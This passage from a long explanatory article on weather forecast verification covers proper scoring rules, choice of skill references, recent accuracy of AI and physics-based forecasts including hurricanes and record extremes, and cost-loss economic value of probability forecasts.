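The same arithmetic gives a fairer view of Finley. If you read his forecasts as probabilities of 0 and 100%, their Brier score is 0.034, against 0.018 for climatology, and their skill is −0.90. If you replace them with the frequencies that actually followed, 0.9% and 28%, their skill rises to 0.14. This exactly matches Doolittle's measure from 1885, as it always does when there are only two kinds of forecast. It slightly overstates Finley's skill, since he could not have known those frequencies in advance. Still, the improvement suggests that his main problem was the yes-or-no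 format.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier worried that forecasters would spend their effort "playing the system" instead of studying the weather. His score gives them no reason to do so. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but states p. With probability q it rains and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore

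q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast doesn't affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 30% and says 30% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 50% to avoid complaints raises the expected score to 0.25.

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, or a strictly proper one if honesty is the only best strategy. It is easy to invent a score that lacks the property. An obvious candidate is the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. Its expected value is

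q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

If q is below one half, the expected absolute error falls as p falls, so it is lowest at a forecast of 0%; if q is above one half, it is lowest at 100%. In the 100-day record, the honest forecasts have an average absolute error of 0.298. Rounding them all to 0 or 100% reduces it to 0.210, an apparent improvement of 30%, but raises the Brier score from 0.149 to 0.210. A weather service that paid bonuses for low absolute error would therefore give its forecasters a reason to say 0% when they believed 40%.

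This matters even if no forecaster is tempted to cheat. Bröcker and Smith argue in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (2006) that an improper score is internally inconsistent, because it can rank a wrong forecast above the distribution the outcome is drawn from. They show this for a score that averages the squared distance between the observed value and every value in the forecast distribution, weighted by probability. Suppose tomorrow's high has a true mean of 15°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. The correct distribution has an expected score of 9 + 9 = 18, while a forecast of exactly 15°C with no uncertainty has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 9. Developers who used this score to choose between models would systematically choose overconfident ones.

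The World Meteorological Organization working group's guide *Forecast verification* points out that even the Brier skill score isn't strictly proper. The score divides by a reference score that depends on the same outcomes, so forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score slightly by stating a probability other than the one they believe. With many forecasts, the possible gain becomes negligible.

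### Scores for other kinds of forecast

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is minus the logarithm of that probability, usually to base 2, which gives a result in bits. The score is 0 for a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and infinite for 0%. For the 100-day record, the average is 0.670 bits, against 0.915 for climatology. The difference of 0.245 bits means the forecasts typically gave the actual outcome about 18% more probability than climatology did (for example, 59% instead of 50%).

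The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Replacing 10% with 0% in the record worsens the Brier score only slightly, but makes the logarithmic score infinite as soon as it rains on one of those days. Raw ensemble probabilities can easily cause this problem, because 50 dry members imply a 0% chance of rain. The infinite penalty makes the score useless for comparing systems that both call a possible event impossible, even if it is arguably a fair penalty for doing so. Bröcker and Smith accept that other scores are necessary in that case.

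*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because its values have a direct meaning. The score also ranks two forecasts in the same order after you convert the forecast quantity to another scale, such as wind speed to wind power, while other proper scores can reverse the order. According to Bröcker and Smith, the statistician I. J. Good liked the logarithmic score so much that in 1952 he suggested tying the Met Office's funding to it.

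For temperature, wind speed and other quantities, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler. A forecast distribution for tomorrow's high gives a probability that the high will be at or below each possible threshold, such as 10°C or 11°C. Once you know the actual high, you calculate a squared error for each threshold, as in the Brier score. The CRPS adds these up over all thresholds, and the result is in degrees.

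Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of exactly 14°C and a 50% chance of exactly 18°C, and the high is 18°C. For every threshold between the two values, the forecast probability of a high at or below the threshold is 0.5 and the outcome is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. Adding this up over the four degrees gives a CRPS of 1°C. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 16°C would have scored 2°C. The CRPS can therefore be used to compare an ensemble with a single forecast. Unlike the logarithmic score, it also takes account of how close the forecast was, so putting all the probability at 17°C scores better than putting it all at 10°C.

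Anomaly correlation is a common measure for forecast maps, such as maps of air pressure. It shows how closely the pattern of forecast anomalies matches the observed pattern. An anomaly is the difference between the value at a point and the climatological average there. A correlation of 1 means the patterns agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. If the average were not subtracted, a temperature forecast could get a high correlation just for having the tropics warmer than the poles.

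However, anomaly correlation measures the pattern of predicted departures from normal but not their size. *Forecast verification* gives an example of ten temperature forecasts with an anomaly correlation of 0.904 and a mean squared error of 10. If each forecast had predicted half the departure from normal, the anomaly correlation would still be 0.904, but the mean squared error would be 22.6.

### Better than which reference?

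A skill of 0.33 depends as much on the reference as on the forecasts. The table gives the skill of the same 100 forecasts against four references. The last row assumes that the weather changed between wet and dry on 30 of the 100 days.

| Reference | Its Brier score | Skill of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 33% every day, the frequency during the record | 0.221 | 0.33 |
| 25% every day, an assumed long-run frequency | 0.228 | 0.35 |
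| 50% every day | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| Persistence: 100% after a wet day, 0% after a dry one | 0.300 | 0.50 |

The first two rows reflect an old disagreement about climatology. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that the reference should use the long-run frequency from earlier years, since nobody knows in advance how wet the next 100 days will be. Murphy agrees that using the frequency from the period being judged understates skill, because it gives forecasters no credit for recognizing that the period will be unusually wet. In a small example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten days. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and a climatological forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so their skill is 0.55 against the 30% forecast and 0.57 against the 20% forecast.

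Persistence is a weak reference in the table, mainly because its forecasts are stated with certainty every day, but it can be very hard to beat for some quantities. Eric Floehr, founder of the forecast-monitoring company ForecastWatch, wrote in Meteorological Technology International in 2026 about trying to build a grading scale with persistence at the bottom. The points on the scale came out in the wrong order in 211 of 1,386 combinations of measure, region and lead time. Persistence beat commercial forecasts on some elements, particularly wind. ForecastWatch now grades companies against forecast providers' errors from 2021 to 2024. A buyer can use these grades to find the most accurate company, but a high grade no longer means that a forecast is better than a simple reference.

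Combining places or seasons can make a forecast appear skillful when it is not. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in a desert town and 70% in a coastal town. A forecaster who knows only these two numbers says 10% in the desert and 70% on the coast every day. The average Brier score is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. A reference forecast of 40%, the combined frequency for both towns, scores 0.24. The forecaster's skill therefore appears to be 0.375, higher than in the 100-day record, but it is zero when measured against each town's own climatology.

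Hamill and Juras (2006) warned in *Measuring forecast skill* that common verification methods were prone to this error, because weather services routinely summarize skill over many locations and dates. Seasons can cause the same error at a single place. If most of the 10% forecasts in the 100-day record were for summer days and most of the 80% forecasts were for winter days, some of the skill of 0.33 would come from knowing the season. Calculating the reference separately for each place and time of year solves this problem, but it requires long weather records.

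Errors in the observations also affect measured skill. Finley admitted that his network of more than 800 reporting stations was too sparse to cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. If the gauge in the 100-day record were wrong on one day in 20, at random, the expected Brier score would rise to 0.169 and the skill would fall to about 0.25, with no change in the forecasts. According to *Forecast verification*, meteorologists can ignore such errors when they are much smaller than the forecast errors. Ignoring them becomes harder to justify as forecasts improve.

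Meteorologists can avoid the gaps between stations by checking forecasts against an analysis instead of station observations. But a model may look better than it is when the analysis comes from the same model and shares its errors.

### Why blurred forecasts can score well

Scores based on average error can also favor unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two neighboring towns, and each is equally likely to be hit. A forecaster can forecast all the rain for one town, split it between both, or forecast none.

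| Forecast | Squared error, both towns added | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in one town, 0 in the other | 0 if right, 800 if wrong | 400 |
| 10 mm in each town | 200 either way | 200 |
| No rain in either town | 400 either way | 400 |

The blurred forecast of 10 mm in each town gets by far the best score, although it describes something that cannot happen. A forecaster who predicts the storm but puts it in the wrong town gets a penalty of 800, twice the penalty for predicting no storm, because the error counts once where rain was forecast and again where it fell. Using absolute errors doesn't solve the problem. With three equally likely towns instead of two, a forecast of no rain anywhere has the lowest average absolute error.

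The same effect helps explain why the average of an ensemble usually has a smaller error than its individual members. In a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50, the average squared error of the ensemble mean is about half that of a single member. Averaging removes details on which the members disagree, such as the exact position of a storm, and keeps what they have in common. The mean is therefore a good estimate of temperature but a poor guide to how hard it might rain. Training an AI weather model to minimize squared error tends to smooth out uncertain details for the same reason.

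A lower average error is therefore not enough to show that one model forecasts storms better than another. One alternative, the fractions skill score, compares the share of an area where forecast rain exceeds a threshold with the share where observed rain does. With a threshold of 15 mm and an area that includes both towns, the forecast of 20 mm in the wrong town gets a perfect score of 1, because half the area exceeds the threshold in both cases. The blurred forecast gets 0, because it never reaches 15 mm. If the area is only as large as one town, the forecast for the wrong town also gets 0. Meteorologists calculate the score for areas of increasing size to find the scale at which a forecast becomes useful.

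## How accurate weather forecasts are now

Meteorologists often say that weather forecasts have gained one day per decade since about 1980, meaning that a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. This rule describes forecasts of large weather systems several days ahead. Accuracy varies much more for forecasts of rain, wind or temperature at one place.

### From the next few hours to day 5

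When predicting the next few hours, forecasters usually know where the large weather systems are and are mostly uncertain about local detail, such as which town a shower will hit. The best global model is not always the best source for that detail. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that ECMWF's advisory committee noted that other centres still do better for some weather near the ground, mostly at shorter range and especially for precipitation.

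The Met Office has published figures on its one-day and five-day forecasts for the winter of 2025/26, based on about 120 sites around the UK. They show how often each forecast was within a fixed margin of the observed value.

| Forecast | Allowed error | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature | 2°C | 96% | 74% |
| Lowest temperature | 2°C | 83% | 58% |
| Wind speed | 5 knots (9 km/h) | 89% | 76% |
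| Wind direction | 22.5° | 73% | 49% |

The forecast high was off by more than 2°C about one time in 25 when forecast one day ahead, and one time in four when forecast five days ahead. These percentages don't measure skill, because climatology would also have come within 2°C on some days. Wind speed forecasts still seem accurate at five days, but that may be partly because 5 knots is a generous margin when winds are light. The wind direction result is more impressive than it looks, since a random guess would be right less than a fifth of the time.

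### Days 6 to 15

ECMWF's forecasts for this range have improved twice in quick succession, first through an upgrade to its physics-based model in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier report that the upgrade improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, and that it improved the ensemble's upper-air forecasts more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Large errors in near-surface temperature and wind became about 10% less frequent. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* says instead that the errors themselves fell by 10%, but the narrower claim about large errors fits better with an overall gain of several percent. Precipitation forecasts improved by only 0.5 to 1%.

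The second came from AI. ECMWF began running a single AI forecast operationally in February 2025 and an AI ensemble that July. For most variables, the AI forecasts have errors 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based forecasts. Precipitation forecasts are about 10% better, which Haiden and Chevallier equate to half a day to a day of extra lead time. At the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken five to ten years.

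However, the AI models' advantage doesn't extend to every use. ECMWF's advisers say the AI model leads on wind speed, especially over Europe and flatter land. But in Kocsis and Baran's station test, the raw physics-based wind forecasts were substantially better at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. The AI model's coarser grid could explain much of this gap. Statistical correction removed most of the difference, leaving the physics-based model ahead mainly at short lead times. Anyone who corrects forecasts for a particular site may therefore gain little by switching models, at least for wind.

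### Weeks 3 to 6 and whole seasons

The ocean and land surface influence a season's average weather, but they have only a weak effect on a single week just beyond the two-week limit. Much of the skill in weeks 3 to 6 comes from a few large, slow patterns. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of tropical thunderstorms that moves eastward around the globe over a month or two. Another is a sudden stratospheric warming, which disrupts the winds high above the Arctic and can affect the weather below for weeks. Forecasts for this range therefore describe how a week is likely to differ from normal, rather than the weather on each day.

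Haiden and Chevallier found that ECMWF's physics-based forecasts outside the tropics have kept improving for week 2, but that the trend for weeks 3 and 4 is only marginally significant. On 4 December 2026 ECMWF announced that it had begun running an experimental AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that the model moves forward 24 hours at a time instead of six, so errors have fewer steps to build up. ECMWF left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and used those years for testing, because the important patterns occur only a few times a year.

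The new model matches the physics-based ensemble from week 2 to week 6 and has much smaller systematic errors. Its forecasts of the thunderstorms in the Madden–Julian Oscillation stay skillful about eight days longer. But matching the ensemble is a modest achievement, because the ensemble has little skill this far ahead. The model's forecast for Christmas week 2026, made from conditions on 29 November, shows most of Europe about 1°C warmer than normal. ECMWF describes this as a shift in likelihood rather than a precise forecast.

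These are also the developer's own results. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026) describes a public contest in which outside teams can compare their AI methods at this range. The contest has completed its first year, and ECMWF scheduled a webinar for September 2026 to present the latest rankings. Leading teams from China, Europe and the United States were due to present their methods there. ECMWF plans to keep the contest going as a long-term benchmark.

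Seasonal forecasts depend heavily on El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. Neither was strong in 2025, and ECMWF's seasonal forecasts had modest skill. They captured the broad temperature pattern of the northern summer but missed a cold winter in North America, and they were generally worse in the southern hemisphere, especially over Australia.

In 2026 there was a very strong El Niño, which tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, and NOAA predicted a below-normal Atlantic season. CBS News' *First major 2026 Atlantic hurricane forecast predicts below-average season* (2026) reports that Colorado State University predicted nine named storms and four hurricanes. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that there were 10 named storms and one hurricane, compared with averages of 14 and seven. The university's forecast was three hurricanes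 too high, but predicting the average would have been six too high. One season can't establish skill, though, and years with a strong El Niño are easier to predict than most.

### Hurricane track and strength

Public records of forecast accuracy are particularly good for individual hurricanes. Every year the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its official forecasts, and the models its forecasters use, with each storm's reconstructed path and wind speed. The errors below come from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The last row is for a reference forecast based only on climatology and persistence. A nautical mile is 1.85 km.

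| Average track error in 2025, nautical miles | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official NHC forecast | 31 | 81 | 169 | 27 | 53 | 112 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 26 | 67 | 173 | 28 | 45 | 87 |
| ECMWF (physics-based) | 38 | 103 | 175 | 35 | 71 | 136 |
| US GFS (physics-based) | 46 | 129 | 362 | 30 | 78 | 159 |
| HCCA (corrected blend of models) | 31 | 87 | 162 | 26 | 57 | 121 |
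| Climatology and persistence | 89 | 294 | 429 | 72 | 231 | 404 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's in the Atlantic and 14% lower in the eastern Pacific. The small difference at five days in the Atlantic is weak evidence, because it comes from 59 forecasts, many for the same storms. The official forecast is also not fully independent of AI models, because NHC forecasters began using them in real time in the 2025 season.

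Errors in forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, reported record accuracy in the Atlantic at every lead time. In 2025, forecasts set no records in the Atlantic but set records in the eastern Pacific at every lead time from one to five days.

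Wind speed is harder to forecast, partly because some storms strengthen very quickly.

| Average error in maximum wind in 2025, knots | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official NHC forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| HAFS-A (physics-based, for hurricanes) | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
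| ECMWF (physics-based) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| US GFS (physics-based) | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| HCCA (corrected blend of models) | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| Climatology and persistence | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

Official forecasts of Atlantic storm winds had larger errors in 2025 than in the previous five years, but more skill. The average error five days ahead was 20.4 knots, up from 13.6 knots. The storms were unusually hard to forecast, and the reference forecast's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. Skill, the percentage by which the official error is smaller than the reference error, therefore rose from 32% to 46%.

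ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025, but it had no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Haiden and Chevallier attribute its larger intensity errors to its tendency to make storms too weak. DeepMind's results show that not all AI models have trouble with intensity. ECMWF's physics-based model also did worse than the reference on wind speed at all three lead times in the eastern Pacific. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the AI model's intensity error to a third when applied to 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet apply to the AI ensemble.

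NHC usually publishes its results the following spring, so the figures for 2026 are preliminary. Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports calculations by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, covering the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's. On intensity, DeepMind and NHC were about level, and the HCCA blend did best. NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to avoid large changes from one forecast to the next, which make evacuations harder to plan. DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, were more accurate than NHC's but at first changed far more between forecasts.

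The Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, in which the AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service also predicted the storm's track better than their physics-based counterparts. The physics-based ensembles were at least a day late on landfall. One storm is weak evidence about a model, but these results agree with wider results from two seasons.

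### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

Most of the AI results so far are averages over all kinds of weather. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) accept that AI models do very well on simple overall measures such as mean squared error, but argue that these measures don't show where and when the forecasts are useful. The measures reward blurred forecasts, and forecasts can score well on them despite broken physical relationships, such as the balance between air pressure and wind. Bröcker and colleagues also point out that most tests, including those of physics-based models, cover only one or a few years. They want more tests against actual observations and on events that matter to users, such as windstorms and heatwaves.

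Record-breaking weather is especially hard for AI models to forecast, because their training data may contain nothing as extreme at that place. The equations in a physics-based model are not limited to the range of past weather. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models on record heat, cold and wind, and compared them with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how many records would be broken and how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

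*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results can't support such a strong conclusion. The AI models gave single forecasts, and training to minimize squared error pushes such a forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a high of 42°C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 37°C. The average is 37.5°C. This forecast minimizes the expected squared error, but it is 4.5°C too low on the days that reach 42°C. A physics-based run gives one possible outcome instead of the average, so it will sometimes predict 42°C. Checking only the days when a record was broken leaves out the days when the run predicted a record and none came.

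*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table shows three measures applied to a place where the old record is 40°C.

| Forecast and outcome | Squared error | Squared error on record days only | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 39°C, actual high 41°C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
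| Forecast 41°C, actual high 39°C | 4 | Not counted | 3 |

The second measure ignores false alarms. The third counts them three times as heavily as missed records when both are equally far from the threshold. Biegert and colleagues used the same data for every model and found that the physics-based model tended to score better on the second measure, while AI models generally scored better on the third. The AI models predicted too few records, while the physics-based model predicted more and produced more false alarms. These differences came mainly from poor calibration rather than how well the models could tell extreme occasions from ordinary ones.

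*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected calibration errors in single forecasts from every model in the same way, and found that two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most information about extremes in most settings, including records. But the correction used the same outcomes it was then scored on, so the results measure what the forecasts could achieve, not what users would have received.

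A fairer test is to compare ensembles, which give a probability of a record. Two studies from October 2026 did this, one by Van Velthoven and colleagues and the other, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues.

| Study | AI forecasts | ECMWF physics-based forecasts | Weather tested | Measure | Better on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
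| Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | Single forecast | Heat, cold, wind | Number of records forecast; errors when records fell | Physics-based |
| *Towards Fair Comparisons* | The same three | Single forecast | Temperature, wind, pressure, precipitation | Weighted CRPS after correction | AI in most settings |
| Biegert and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Single forecast | Heat, cold, wind in 2022 | Five measures | Depends on the measure |
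| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Four ensembles | Ensemble | Heat, cold, wind in 2022 | Weighted CRPS; Brier score | AI on heat and cold, mixed on wind |
| Wessel and colleagues | Two ensembles | Ensemble, raw and corrected | Heat in 2022 | Weighted CRPS; Brier score; calibration | AI |

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind over land, up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better than those of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. Statistical correction improved the physics-based forecasts by 14%, so they were still less accurate than the AI forecasts. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than any member of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its local record, the temperature was higher than any of the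 50 physics-based members had forecast, even 12 hours earlier.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid and tested forecasts up to ten days ahead. On record heat, four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at two days, but only 2 to 10% better at ten days. For WeatherNext 2, which is in both studies, about 99% of the improvement on record heat at two days came from occasions when no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events well, but it is different from better predicting the heatwaves that do occur. For wind, three of the AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's at two days and the fourth scored 29% worse.

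The answer also depends on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which the two AI models had been trained on. Against ERA5, an older reconstruction of past weather, the physics-based ensemble did better on some measures and at some times of day. Only about half of the records in ERA5 were also records in the operational analysis. They therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models were again better on record heat, by 7 to 10% at 72 hours and 16 to 19% at 84 hours. This check is the best evidence in the dispute because it doesn't depend on which analysis a model was trained to reproduce. But it covers only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its physics-based ensemble a finer grid. Neither ensemble study tested record rainfall.

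## Why an imperfect forecast can be worth using

Whether a forecast is worth acting on depends on what people can do about the weather, what that costs them and what they stand to lose, as well as on the forecast's accuracy. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Allan Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and become valuable only by influencing decisions.

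### When protection pays

Meteorologists usually study such decisions with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against a particular kind of weather. If they don't pay and the weather comes, they lose an amount L. For example, a market trader can rent a waterproof cover for £20 a day. Without it, rain would ruin £100 worth of her stock.

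If the chance of rain is p, renting the cover costs C whether it rains or not. Going without it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is pL. Renting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or

p > C/L

C/L is the cost-loss ratio. The trader's is 0.2, so she should rent the cover whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. If covers cost £60, she should rent one only when the chance is above 60%. The rule uses the stated probability without adjusting it, which is one practical reason to want calibrated forecasts.

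### What the 100-day record is worth

Suppose the trader follows this rule through the invented 100-day record. She rents the cover on the 30 days with a forecast of 40% and the 20 days with a forecast of 80%, which costs 50 × 0.2L = 10L. It rains on five of the other 50 days, which adds losses of 5L. Her total is 15L, or £1,500.

Without forecasts, she could rent the cover every day, at a cost of 20, or never rent it and lose 33. Her best fixed policy therefore costs 20. With perfect forecasts she would rent it only on the 33 wet days, at a cost of 6.6. Potential economic value is the share of the saving from perfect forecasts that she gets from the actual ones:

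value = (best fixed policy − actual forecasts) ÷ (best fixed policy − perfect forecasts) = (20 − 15) ÷ (20 − 6.6) = 0.37

A value of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, 0 means they save nothing, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore them. Here is the same calculation for users with other cost-loss ratios.

| C/L | Forecasts on which to protect | Cost with forecasts | Best fixed policy | Perfect forecasts | Value |
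|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All | 5 | 5 (always protect) | 1.65 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40% and 80% | 15 | 20 (always protect) | 6.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.33 | 40% and 80% | 21.5 | 33 (either) | 10.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 29 | 33 (never protect) | 19.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | None | 33 | 33 (never protect) | 29.7 | 0 |

The forecasts are worthless to the first and last users because they never change what those users do. The user at 0.05 protects even when the chance of rain is only 10%, and the user at 0.9 does not protect even when it is 80%.

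Value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, here 0.33, because always protecting and never protecting then cost the same. Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that this holds for yes-or-no forecasts in general, and that the highest value equals Peirce's 1884 measure. Finley's tornado forecasts scored 0.523 on that measure. In this model, they would have given someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.018 just over half the benefit of perfect forecasts, even though 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

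### Why probabilities help more people than a yes or no

Suppose the forecaster in the 100-day record announces "rain" when the chance is above 50% and "dry" otherwise. The trader rents the cover on only 20 days, which costs 4, and it rains on 17 of the other 80. Her total is 21, more than the 20 she would spend if she ignored the forecasts and rented every day. The total for the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.6 is still 29, because thresholds of 50% and 60% happen to select the same days.

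A yes-or-no forecast can help only users whose cost-loss ratio lies between the frequency of the event after a "no" and its frequency after a "yes". In the record, these frequencies are 21% and 80%. The original probabilities help every user with a ratio from 0.1 to 0.8. No single threshold suits both the trader and the user whose ratio is 0.6. Announcing "rain" whenever the probability is at least 20% would help the trader but leave the other user worse off than with no forecast.

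The trader does well using the probabilities, but she has many false alarms. She rents the cover on 50 days, and 22 of them are dry. Renting only on the 80% days would cut the false alarms from 22 to 4, but her total cost would rise from 15 to 21.

Roulston and Smith apply the same reasoning to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimate that sending six villagers out for an hour costs $60 and that a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, and up to 90% of his alarms could be false. The share is lower if he is often more certain than that. Likewise, the trader acts at a 20% chance, but only 44% of her rentals turn out to be unnecessary.

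Some businesses already act on uncertain forecasts. Smith describes an electricity generating company that buys extra gas when there is a moderate chance of a cold spell. Buying gas it turns out not to need several times a year costs the company little, because it can buy less the following week, while running short would be very expensive. Shopkeepers can stock up on soft drinks before a possible heatwave for the same reason. Smith thinks much of the unused value in forecasts lies in unremarkable weather rather than in severe storms.

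### Value curves from real forecasts

A value curve plots a forecast's value against the user's cost-loss ratio. Richardson gives an early example, using ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in the winter of 2001/02. The single forecast gave users with ratios near 0.3 about 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but it gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble helped users across a much wider range. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* reports that even one day ahead, most users gained more from an ensemble than from a single forecast. The exceptions had ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5.

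Almeida, Otero and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), using Aardvark, an AI model that works directly from observations. They turned its single forecast into an ensemble of 49 by adding randomness inside the network and training it further. They tested both versions on temperatures and winds in the top tenth for each weather station. The ranges in brackets are the cost-loss ratios at which the forecasts had positive value.

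| Event | Days ahead | Highest value, single forecast | Highest value, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually warm | 1 | 0.47 (0.06–0.56) | About 0.7 (0.01–0.71) |
| Unusually warm | 10 | About 0.05 | About 0.27 |
| Unusually windy | 1 | 0.23 (0.08–0.28) | 0.34 (0.04–0.25) |
| Unusually windy | 7 | 0 | 0 |

By day 10 the single forecast of warm weather has lost nearly all its value, while the ensemble still offers about a quarter of the benefit of a perfect forecast. But for strong winds one day ahead, users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.25 and 0.28 gain something from the single forecast and nothing from the ensemble, whose probabilities hadn't been statistically corrected. Both versions are less skillful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

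Low cost-loss ratios matter most in practice. Richardson lists the few published estimates: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The forecaster in the 100-day record never gives a probability below 10%, so only a few of these users could benefit.

Forecasts of extremes can be useful at much lower ratios. *GenCast* (2023), the paper introducing an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an agency that can prepare relief supplies for extreme heat at a twentieth of the cost of being unprepared. At that ratio, the AI ensemble had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI ensembles with ECMWF's. For rain and wind,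 all of them provided little if any value at ratios below 0.01. At a ratio of 0.01, a user needs to know whether the chance of an event is above or below 1%, but each member of a 50-member ensemble represents 2%.

Potential economic value can be higher than the value a real user gets from a forecast. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) explains that researchers usually try many probability thresholds and report the best result for each cost-loss ratio. A real user has to choose a threshold in advance.

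In the overconfident version of the 100-day record, it rained on 10 of the 50 days given a 10% chance. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 who trusted the forecasts would protect only on the 40% and 80% days and spend 17.5, whereas protecting every day would have cost 15. The forecasts' actual value to that person is therefore −0.25. A value curve would show zero, because it uses the threshold that works best in hindsight, which here means protecting every day.

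### Where the model is too simple

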